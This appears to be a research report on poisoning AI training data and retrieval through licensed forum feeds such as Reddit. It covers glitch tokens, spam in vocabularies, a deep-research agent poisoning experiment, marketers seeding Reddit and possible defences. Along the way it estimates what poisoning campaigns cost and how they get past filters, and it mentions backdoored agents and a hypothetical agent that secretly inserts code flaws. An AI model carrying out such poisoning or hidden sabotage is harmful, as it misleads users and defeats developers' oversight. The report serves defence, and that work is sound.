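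| Product promotion on Reddit | Retrieval, and perhaps training later | Yes |

### Reddit usernames in OpenAI's vocabulary

A developer fixes a model's vocabulary of tokens before training starts. The usual method is to take a sample of text, merge the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often into one token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. A common word such as "kettle" becomes a single token, while a rare name such as Tarnwick stays in several pieces. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and used the same vocabulary for GPT-3.

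*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, February 2023) described tokens that made OpenAI's models misbehave. When a user asked GPT-3 to repeat one of these "glitch tokens", it might substitute another word, avoid the request or insult the user. One was SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username.

A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023), traced several of the names to r/counting, a community whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The vocabulary contained all or part of the usernames of at least six of its most active members. Willison reported that one of them had written 163,477 posts there and that even GPT-4 garbled that user's name. The names may have come from the posts themselves or from copies of the community's leaderboard, which a bot maintained and which also appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

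OpenAI probably built the vocabulary from text that included the counting posts or the leaderboard, then filtered that text out before training the model. The names kept their tokens, but the model had almost no examples to learn their use from. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) tested the general mechanism on OLMo, an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. The less often a token had appeared in training, the more strongly the model's parameters indicated that it was undertrained.

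The problem also spread to models from other developers who reused the GPT-2 vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested 999 suspicious tokens in each model and counted a token as a failure if the model gave it less than a 1 per cent probability when prompted to repeat it. The largest GPT-2 model failed on 67 of them, Microsoft's Phi-2 on 103 and the open model GPT-J on 200. SolidGoldMagikarp was among the failures in Phi-2 and GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

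A few accounts can therefore have a lasting effect on several companies' models. One member of r/counting wrote more than twice the 77,000 posts estimated earlier for a campaign about Tarnwick kettles, and nobody removed them because the community exists to post numbers. But the only effect was a badly trained token. This method could not teach a model that a kettle never needs descaling, because a vocabulary holds pieces of text rather than claims.

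Most glitch tokens came from sources other than r/counting. Watkins and Rumbelow traced some of these to shopping sites, game logs and a Japanese mobile game. Two were the usernames of Bitcoin developers. One of the developers suggested, in a comment on the original post, that commercially funded attacks on them on Reddit had put their names into the data. If so, the attacks would have left a trace in OpenAI's models by accident. Other commenters disputed his explanation, and nobody has settled the question.

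### Spam and hoaxes in training data

The new vocabulary OpenAI gave GPT-4o in 2024 included spam. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts label every Chinese token of more than two characters. The experts judged 773, or 46.6 per cent, to be junk, mostly from gambling and pornography sites. The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained no such tokens, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 contained 17. GPT-4o explained 44 per cent of the junk tokens correctly, compared with 88 per cent of normal ones. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used the same vocabulary.

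Some of this text probably came from otherwise respectable pages. In a public collection of crawled text, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found an ordinary Chinese news page with spam at its beginning and end, including a gambling phrase that appeared 67 times. They also estimate that pages connected with one adult performer made up about 0.5 per cent of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. They inferred this from a token's position in the vocabulary, since common strings tend to enter it earlier. OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm the estimate.

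Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, asked GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight models to translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens, because a phrase can be in a model's vocabulary without the model having trained on it. The models recognised some, including a phrase advertising free pornography, so text containing those phrases had probably reached the training data. They were more likely to recognise tokens that appeared more often on GitHub, with a moderate correlation of 0.448. GitHub hosts both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learnt some of the spam phrases from those lists.

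These cases show that text a commercial developer would surely have preferred to leave out can still get into its data. They are poor evidence about licensed feeds, because the text probably came from web crawls. The spammers also repeated their text many times, and a developer who removes duplicates would discard most of the copies.

A hoax on Chinese Wikipedia is closer to the kind of fluent, false text that a poisoner would write. One editor created hundreds of articles about invented episodes in Russian history, and the hoax went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022. Anyone who trained a model on a full copy of Chinese Wikipedia from those years would have included the articles that existed at the time. The editor was not trying to influence AI, and nobody seems to have measured whether any model learnt the invented history. But the articles stayed up long enough for developers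 to copy them, which is the hardest thing for a planted text to do.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, advised people to add glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stick. The advice came from a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*). Some coverage linked the mistake to the contract Google had signed with Reddit three months before.

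The joke appears to have reached the answer through retrieval. AI Overviews draw on pages that Google's search engine finds, and the joke had been on a public page for years. Within days, Google also limited how AI Overviews use forum posts for questions where those posts could mislead, which it could do without retraining a model. The case is therefore little evidence of whether Google trained on Reddit's licensed text, but it shows that an answer can repeat an obvious joke from a single old comment.

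### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect their real purpose is to get the stories into chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false stories from the network in about a third of their answers. Seven of the ten linked to the network's articles, which suggests that they had looked the stories up rather than learnt them in training.

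Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* disputed that account. They tested four chatbots, and only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. They argued that chatbots cite the network mainly on obscure subjects that few reliable sites cover, so a search finds little else.

The two audits are not directly comparable. NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods that the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted the chatbot to produce disinformation. This method tests how a chatbot behaves under pressure, but it overstates how often ordinary users would see the stories. Both audits mostly tested products that could search the web, so neither shows that the network changed a model through training.

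The strongest evidence about training concerns a different Russian source, the state broadcaster RT. DFRLab got Meta's model to reproduce an RT article almost word for word. Pravda also publishes on its own sites, so it is not an example of the kind of attack considered here. But an obscure subject would help a forum poster in the same way. If hardly anybody else has written about Tarnwick kettles, a search may find only the poster's text.

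### The deep-research experiment

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured how much a planted comment can influence deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. They tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about 11 subjects, including dating apps, antivirus software and restaurants in Austin.

User-generated content made up between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages when the researchers reworded a question. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about vacuum cleaners. An attacker can therefore guess which thread to post in without knowing exactly what users will ask.

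The researchers used software to intercept search results on their way to the agents and add about 13 words promoting an invented product to the entry for one popular page, so nothing was posted online. Reddit blocks simple requests for its pages, so the agents normally received only a search engine's excerpt of about 25 words. The planted sentence was about half as long as that genuine text.

| Agent | Agent retrieved the altered page | Report named the invented product | Report named it when the agent had retrieved the page |
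|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's headline result of 38 to 51 per cent comes from the last column. The middle column matters more to a user because it shows the chance of seeing the invented product, which was between 22 and 37 per cent. In one example, Co-STORM described an invented restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the altered Reddit thread.

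When the agents retrieved the altered page, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100 per cent of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. A local breakdown service is unremarkable in a forum thread, whereas a model already has a lot of information about cryptocurrencies and may be unlikely to add an unknown one.

A second test is more relevant to companies with licensed feeds, which can include whole threads instead of short excerpts. The researchers took full Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them for each subject. The added text made up at most 4 per cent of the text the agent retrieved, but the invented product appeared in 18 to 31 per cent of reports. A real attacker might do better by collecting votes to move the comment towards the top.

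After moderators of supplement communities reported real attempts of this kind, the team ran another 460 questions based on Reddit posts about substances with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 46 of the reports, or 10 per cent. The rate was lower than in the main experiment because the questions were more varied, and the agent came across the planted text for only about a fifth of them.

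Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did not test whether moderators would remove their text, and they chose subjects where forum advice is common and manipulation might be profitable. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model by 2026 standards. A stronger model might be less likely to accept claims about an unknown brand, although the study did not test this.

The team could not attack commercial products without posting on the real web, so it only counted how often they cited user-generated content. Such content made up 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1 per cent) in Google's Gemini Deep Research and three of 748 in OpenAI's version. The difference suggests that a company's choice of sources may matter more than the model, and that a comment planted for one chatbot may never appear in another.

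### Companies that seed Reddit

Marketers have a clear reason to plant text on Reddit. It was the most cited site in Google's AI Overviews between August 2024 and June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators blamed companies secretly promoting their products there to influence chatbots.

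The following month, moderators of a business software community banned promotional posts after a flood of marketing (EMARKETER, *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*). Reddit itself is fighting stealth marketing aimed at chatbots (Bloomberg, *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI*, 2026).

These reports show that companies try to influence chatbots, but not how often they succeed. Most claims of success come from marketing firms, which have services to sell. Moderators see the posts but usually can't see who paid for them.

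Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* shows how hard it is to find out whether planted text has reached AI systems. Astroturfing is paid promotion disguised as spontaneous opinion. Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six communities about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, 11.3 per cent of brand mentions came from the 5 per cent of accounts that mentioned brands most, compared with 7.9 per cent expected by chance. For one brand, the figures were 31 and 8 per cent.

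This could be a sign of paid promotion, but the accounts were on average 4.5 years old and active in 66 communities, just like a comparison group. An enthusiast who recommends the same knife to everybody leaves the same pattern as a paid promoter, so the data aren't enough to tell them apart. A developer screening a licensed feed would have the same difficulty unless Reddit supplied non-public information.

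Marketers target retrieval because it is cheaper than influencing training data. EMARKETER reports that one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or about $25 to $71 each. At that rate, the 77,000 posts estimated earlier for the kettle campaign would cost between $1.9 million and $5.5 million, and would only slightly shift a small model's preference. A single mention in the right thread could reach a chatbot's answers within days for less than $100.

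Influence through retrieval is cheap but easy to lose. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports data from a marketing-software company showing that Reddit's share of the sources ChatGPT cites fell within days in August 2026. A company that had paid for mentions on Reddit could have lost much of their value in that time, through no action of its own.

However, a post that marketers planted for retrieval can also end up in training, because Reddit's contracts can cover both. A later model could learn from the same peptide advert that a chatbot looked up in 2026. A moderator's ban on new posts doesn't remove older ones, so even a developer who collects only posts that are still up would collect them. If planted text from a licensed forum has already influenced a commercial model, this kind of advertising is the most likely source.

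### No confirmed case of a poisoned licensed feed

None of the cases above shows that someone deliberately changed a commercial model through licensed text. The Zurich researchers and the attacker who promoted malicious software on Stack Overflow were trying to reach human readers, and nobody outside the AI companies knows whether their posts went into training. There is no sign of a confirmed case elsewhere either. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it sounds, because some of the three kinds of poisoning would be harder to notice than others.

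A backdoor would stay hidden in ordinary use, as it did in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, and a successful attacker would want to keep the trigger secret.

Belief manipulation is visible to everyone but looks like an ordinary mistake. If a chatbot said that Tarnwick kettles never need descaling, most users would assume it had made this up or repeated an honest error. Proving otherwise would require showing that the model learnt the claim in training, finding the posts it learnt from, and showing that their authors intended to deceive.

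Only the developer can do the middle step reliably, and its own records may not be enough if it has rewritten the posts. A developer that found poison would have little to gain from announcing it, because the news would embarrass the company and the platform that sold it the text, and could help other attackers. Licensed feeds are also fairly new, and the rush to plant text on Reddit for chatbots to pick up has become noticeable only in 2026. Models trained on much of that text may not be available yet.

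Flaws can go unnoticed even when anyone could look for them. The usernames were in GPT-2's published vocabulary from 2019 but did not get wide attention until Rumbelow and Watkins publicized them in 2023. A backdoor would be harder to find because there is no list of backdoors to search.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence should count. Let p be the probability that poisoning has happened, as judged before considering the lack of reports, and let d be the chance that a real case would have become public by now. Assuming nobody reports a case that didn't happen, the revised probability is:

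P(poisoned, given no report) = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 50 per cent. For crude poisoning that makes a popular chatbot produce obvious nonsense, d might be 80 per cent, and the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. For a careful backdoor, d might be 10 per cent, and the probability falls only to 47 per cent. The lack of reports is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone has caused obvious damage through a licensed feed, but it is only weak evidence against quiet attacks.

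## What can platforms and developers do to keep poisoned text out?

Several simple defences would each stop part of a poisoning campaign, but nobody seems to have published a test of any of them on a licensed feed. The best supported is to wait about a week after a post appears, then drop it if moderators have removed it. Filters built to recognise poison have done badly on fluent text, so most of the useful measures rely on who wrote a post and what happened to it afterwards.

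### Accounts, rate limits and coordinated posting

Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners require a login, limit how fast people can post and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. They had ordinary websites in mind, many of which let strangers comment without an account. Reddit and Stack Overflow already do some version of all three, so licensed forums like these could only tighten their existing controls.

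A minimum account age would delay a campaign more than prevent it. It would also shut out newcomers, including people who open a new account to ask about an illness or a debt. It would have missed any paid promoters among the long-standing accounts in Vijeh's study of knife communities.

Requiring proof of identity would keep out more poisoned text, because every fake account would need a real person behind it. But many people write candidly on Reddit because nobody knows who they are, and a platform that collected identity documents would have to keep them secure. A platform could still allow anonymous posting and send buyers only verified users' posts, though that feed would be much smaller.

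Rate limits stop floods of posts, but they would not have stopped the Zurich researchers, whose accounts each posted about once every two or three days. A limit strict enough to block accounts posting at that pace would also block most ordinary users.

Detecting coordinated posting suits the problem better, because a poisoner needs many posts that push in the same direction. At the Zurich rate of 50 posts per account, the illustrative campaign of 1,850 posts would take 37 accounts, and a platform that links a few of them may find the rest. Only the platform can do this well, because outsiders cannot see login records or hidden posting histories. The method works less well against small campaigns, which leave few accounts or posts to link.

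### What a contract could require

A developer that licenses text can ask the seller for protections it would not get by crawling. Public descriptions of the Reddit and Stack Overflow deals mention few of these protections, though the contracts may contain more.

| Clause | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before delivery for training | Slightly older text | Posts that nobody ever removes |
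| Notice of every removal, binding on the buyer | Tracking each post through the buyer's files | Models already trained |
| Moderation and author signals with each post | Users' privacy | Accounts that look normal |
| Audit rights | Staff time and trade secrets | Whatever the auditors don't sample |
| Notice of manipulation campaigns | Embarrassment for the platform | Campaigns the platform hasn't found |

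A waiting period gives moderators time to act before the buyer takes its copy. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, similarly recommends that sites such as Wikipedia freeze edits long enough for somebody to review them before the snapshot goes out. On Reddit, a week would cover nearly all the removals that moderators eventually make, and the delay hardly matters for training. Retrieval needs fresh posts, so the platform could keep the live stream for retrieval and send a delayed copy for training. The agencies caution that the method depends on curators who can spot a malicious edit.

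Removal notices should cover posts that volunteer moderators take down, which Reddit's published rules for buyers leave out. Notices would be more useful if they included the reason for removal. A developer might well keep a good answer that a moderator removed for being off topic, but would want to drop a post removed as spam, along with the author's other posts.

Platforms could send developers information about authors, such as an account's age, its record of removed posts and the platform's estimate of how likely the account is to be fake. Sending these details for millions of named users would be intrusive, so a platform could send a rough risk score instead. Wikimedia Enterprise already does something similar by attaching to each edit an estimate of how likely editors are to undo it.

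The platform and the buyer could audit each other. The platform would check that the buyer had deleted what it was told to delete, and the buyer would check the moderation it is paying for, perhaps by having its own staff examine a random sample of posts.

Of the five measures, having platforms notify developers of manipulation campaigns may achieve the most for the effort it takes. By late April 2025, Reddit had a list of the Zurich accounts and could have sent the post numbers to Google and OpenAI with almost no effort. It is not publicly known whether Reddit did so.

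### What official guidance asks of data buyers

No official document specifically covers forum feeds, but three sets of guidance cover bought data in general. The NSA wrote its May 2025 guidance with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains that October and revised it in March 2026, when agencies from seven other countries signed on. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists quarantine and testing of data among the main additions.

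China has the most detailed rules, in two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, and the agency's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers how developers collect, process and use training text.

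| Issuer | When buying data | Against poison |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Use authoritative sources where possible; consider making suppliers certify their data | Look for anomalies, filter and check facts before training |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Use reputable providers; write security duties into contracts | Hold outside data on isolated systems and scan it before use |
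| State Administration for Market Regulation | Sample every source; refuse data whose seller won't vouch for its origin, quality and safety | Filter all training data; inspect models regularly for backdoors |

The certificate that the NSA and its partners suggest would state that the data is free from *known* compromised material. A forum could honestly sign it while passing on planted posts that nobody had noticed. The agencies also recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anybody alters a file. A hash can reveal tampering after a dataset is published, but a planted forum post is already poisoned by then, so the hash would still match. The Australian guidance acknowledges this gap.

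The Australian guidance says suppliers should report security incidents when they discover them, which is closer to what a forum's customer needs. This would cover manipulation campaigns if the contract counted them as incidents. The guidance also says adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but its case study doesn't identify a victim, model or source.

The Chinese standards apply the same screening test to bought and crawled text. Developers must test a random sample from each data source, which can be a web domain, a company that supplies data or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, they may not use the source. But this test addresses a different problem from poisoning. A false claim about limescale probably falls into none of the listed categories of harm, and even a large campaign would make up far less than 5 per cent of Reddit.

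The companion standard recommends that developers detect poisoned data and repair or remove it, but this item is optional in compliance assessments. Assessing whether the data is truthful is compulsory, although the standard doesn't explain how to do it. For fine-tuning data, developers must also check for factual errors.

Its rules on provenance may be more useful. Developers must record each sample's source and keep any source information that came with it. If a feed included post numbers in that information, a Chinese developer would have to keep them, making a planted post much easier to find later. It is uncertain how strictly anyone will enforce the standards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the basic standard, has doubts about its tougher measures because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

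The NSA's guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided they are few, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues' 250-document result suggested that adding clean data would not stop a simple backdoor, though it should still limit general damage.

### Should developers prefer trusted sources?

The possible defences Hu and colleagues list include preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. The NSA and Australian guidance make similar recommendations, and the Australian guidance calls avoiding unknown sources simple but effective. Deciding which sources count as trusted is difficult. Oracle's guide *What Is AI Poisoning?* lists government agencies and research institutions as trusted sources, alongside social media platforms that repackage their sites' data for AI training.

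Under that reading, the defence favours a channel that an outsider with a free account can write to. A developer that trusted Reddit's feed more than the open web might filter it less or repeat it more often in training, and either would probably reduce the number of posts an attacker needs.

A developer can reasonably trust Reddit to deliver exactly what its users wrote, especially under a contract, but the contract gives no reason to trust the users. If somebody posts that Tarnwick kettles never need descaling, an honest supplier will deliver that claim unchanged.

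Text from a forum that bans spammers is probably safer than text from a random comment box. Reddit and Stack Overflow have accounts, moderators and votes, while many comment sections on the open web have none of these. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, which would favor licensed forums over a neglected blog. But the advantage comes from the forum's moderation, so it would exist without a contract and would weaken if the moderation did.

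For crawled data, the NSA guidance calls deciding which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommends looking for agreement instead. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. The equivalent for a forum would be to give a claim weight when many unconnected people make it. That would hurt lone experts, such as the only person who has worked out why one model of kettle leaks.

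A developer can avoid most of the dispute by judging posts rather than sites. Whether the text was crawled or licensed, an answer from a ten-year-old account with a long record of good answers deserves more trust than one from a new account.

### Screening at the developer

Developers should at least run licensed text through the same filters as crawled text. When the same post arrives by both routes, they can match the copies first and keep the post only if it passes both sets of rules. However, length rules written for web pages would discard good short answers. Using the same filters would also prevent poisoned text from bypassing them through a license, but it would do little to catch well-written lies.

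A licensed feed is small enough for a language model to screen every post. CPO Magazine criticised the NSA guidance for expecting developers to screen everything they take in, which it considered impossible at the scale of the web. Reddit's users add about 11 million posts and comments a day. If a model read each one along with its thread and some instructions, 400 tokens in all, at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, the screening would cost $440 a day. That is about $160,000 a year, a quarter of one per cent of what OpenAI is thought to pay Reddit. The model would probably catch the kettle claim, because most text about hard water contradicts it. It would do worse with claims that only the manufacturer could check, and it would sometimes discard true claims that sounded odd.

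Limits on how much one author can contribute force an attacker to run more accounts. The illustrative campaign needed 37 accounts, each landing about seven posts, to get 250 documents into training. If the developer kept only one post per author, the attacker would need at least 250 accounts. That rule would discard many useful answers from Stack Overflow, where a small number of experts write a great many of them. A looser rule would keep one post per author about any one product, which would affect few honest reviewers. A similar limit on each thread would stop a group of accounts from filling it with replies that agree with one another. These limits would also have restricted the r/counting posts whose authors' names ended up in OpenAI's vocabulary.

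Graf and colleagues propose that developers separate comments from the rest of the page, then either drop them or filter them more strictly. A feed that delivers each post as its own record already keeps comments separate, and Dolma's rules for Reddit are an example of what the stricter filters might look like.

The same team suggests comparing copies of a page taken at different times and treating new user comments as riskier. Nearly everything on a feed is new, so the comparison is more useful for finding text that has disappeared since delivery. It could also identify new replies in old threads, where few people are left to object. No published results support either use.

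Rewriting text destroys most triggers made of unusual strings but leaves about two-thirds of planted product comparisons intact, so it does little to protect someone buying a kettle.

### Can a filter recognise poison?

Some detectors do very well on the data they were built for. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for training sets that combine several kinds of data, such as pictures and captions. Across 19 poisoned collections, it caught an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples, and at least 90 per cent in each, while wrongly removing 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. The best older filter in the comparison caught 46.9 per cent and wrongly removed 23 per cent. These results may not carry over to forum posts, which usually have no picture to check against the text.

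Results on plain text are much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors, which look for text that differs from the rest, on fine-tuning examples that outsiders had contributed. It ran the detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. Most combinations of detector and text caught no poisoned examples, because the poison read like normal, relevant writing.

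A determined attacker can make poisoned text even harder to filter out, as *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed with fine-tuning data. The researchers told one model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target, using about 100 search patterns and a second model that judged each answer three times. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became more likely to name the target when asked for their favourite things.

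The team tried 11 defences, apparently including a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. They gave one filter a full description of the attack and its target, had a model paraphrase every answer, and trained a classifier on samples of the poison. None of these reliably stopped the effect.

This finding is a warning about filters, but an outsider who supplies a tiny part of a developer's data, such as a forum poster, could not reproduce the conditions of the experiments. In most of them, the whole dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

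Hu and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from the small number of documents that some attacks need. They argue that a filter would need near-perfect recall, meaning that it would have to catch almost every poisoned document. The arithmetic supports them for a filter working alone:

documents the attacker must get as far as the filter = documents needed ÷ (1 − recall)

If 250 poisoned documents are enough, an attacker needs to submit 500 to get past a filter that catches half of them, or 2,500 to get past one that catches 90 per cent. A small team could submit either number.

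Filters work in combination with other defences. Graf and colleagues' formula multiplies together the chances of getting past each step, so every added defence multiplies the number of posts an attacker must write. The table starts with a careless buyer that takes a live stream and ignores removals. It uses the same invented rates as before, in which half of the posts stay up, the feed carries 90 per cent and 30 per cent pass ordinary filters.

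| Defences | Chance that one post gets in | Posts needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters only | 27% | About 930 |
| Removed posts also dropped | 13.5% | About 1,850 |
| Also a poison filter with 50% recall | 6.8% | About 3,700 |
| Also a poison filter with 90% recall | 1.4% | About 18,500 |
| Also a poison filter with 98.4% recall | 0.2% | About 116,000 |

One marketing agency charges $25 to $71 per brand mention. At those prices, the attack in the second row would cost between $46,000 and $131,000, and the one in the last row between $2.9 million and $8.2 million. A defender only needs to raise the price beyond what most attackers will pay. The table also uses the lowest dose that has worked in pretraining, in an attack that only made models produce gibberish. At the last row's rate, an attacker would need 23 million posts to get the 50,000 documents that gave Hu and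 colleagues patchy results into the training data.

Multiplying the rates at which poisoned posts get past each defence is valid only if the defences catch different posts. That assumption is weak for polite, fluent, plausible answers, which moderators tend to leave up, quality filters tend to score highly and anomaly detectors tend to miss. Three defences might stop few more of these posts than one would. Defences that check accounts and timing are more likely to be independent of those that check the text, so combining the two types should help more than adding a second text filter.

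False alarms are the other limit. Olmo 3's pretraining used 3.15 billion documents. If 250 of those were poisoned, a filter that performed as well as TraceGuard would remove 246 of them, along with about 170 million clean documents. That is nearly 700,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, too many to review by hand, so the developer would have to accept losing them.

### Checks on the finished model

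Developers could measure how much planted text gets through by having a platform plant some. With the developer's agreement, the platform would add a few hundred harmless invented facts to the feed, such as the market day in a village that doesn't exist, without showing them to users. The developer would then count how many reached the final training files. This doesn't require a model, and it would give the survival rate that outsiders lack. Asking the trained model about the village would test whether it had learnt the fact, though a failure to answer might only mean that the fact appeared too few times in training. The method can't measure how well moderation catches planted text, because the invented facts never appear on the site.

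To look for belief manipulation, a developer could train two small models, one with the forum's text and one without, and compare how favorably they rate thousands of products. This would take fairly little computing, since the largest model that Graf and colleagues pretrained took about nine hours on four nodes. The Australian guidance recommends a broader version, training several models on different parts of the data, but warns that the cost may not be worthwhile for low-risk systems. A difference between the models would show that the forum's text had changed the ratings, though someone would still have to work out whether the cause was a campaign or many satisfied customers.

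Backdoors are harder to test for because the tester doesn't know the trigger. The Chinese basic standard requires regular inspection for them and suggests further fine-tuning or machine unlearning as remedies. The NSA guidance treats a sudden, dramatic change in performance as a likely sign of an attack, but a well-made backdoor, such as the one Hu and colleagues planted, causes no such change.

Draganov and colleagues audited trained models with an automated interrogator, direct questions and openings such as "My loyalty is to" for the models to complete. These methods sometimes revealed that somebody had tampered with a model, but they worked less well when the behaviour depended on a password. A July 2026 memo from the Israeli research institute INSS describes audits as expensive and remedies after training as immature, and concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent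 poisoning. Developers can also act during training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that favour reliable examples or limit the effect of poisoned ones.

For agents, Hu and colleagues consider checks on actions the most practical defence, because the agent must eventually run the attacker's command whatever the trigger was. A developer can isolate the agent's system, give it only the permissions it needs, restrict it to approved commands, or have a person or a classifier approve risky ones. Official advice, such as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), also calls for security controls around agents. Hu and colleagues did not test any of these checks against their own backdoor, which made the agent download a program and immediately run it. Plenty of legitimate software is installed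 the same way, so a blanket ban would block legitimate work, and a person asked to approve every case might soon stop reading the requests.

These checks also work only when the harm is an action that looks dangerous. Hu and colleagues worry about a coding agent that deliberately writes small flaws into each program it edits, though they leave open whether poisoning could cause this behavior. The checks would also miss a chatbot poisoned to recommend a particular kettle, because it takes no action.
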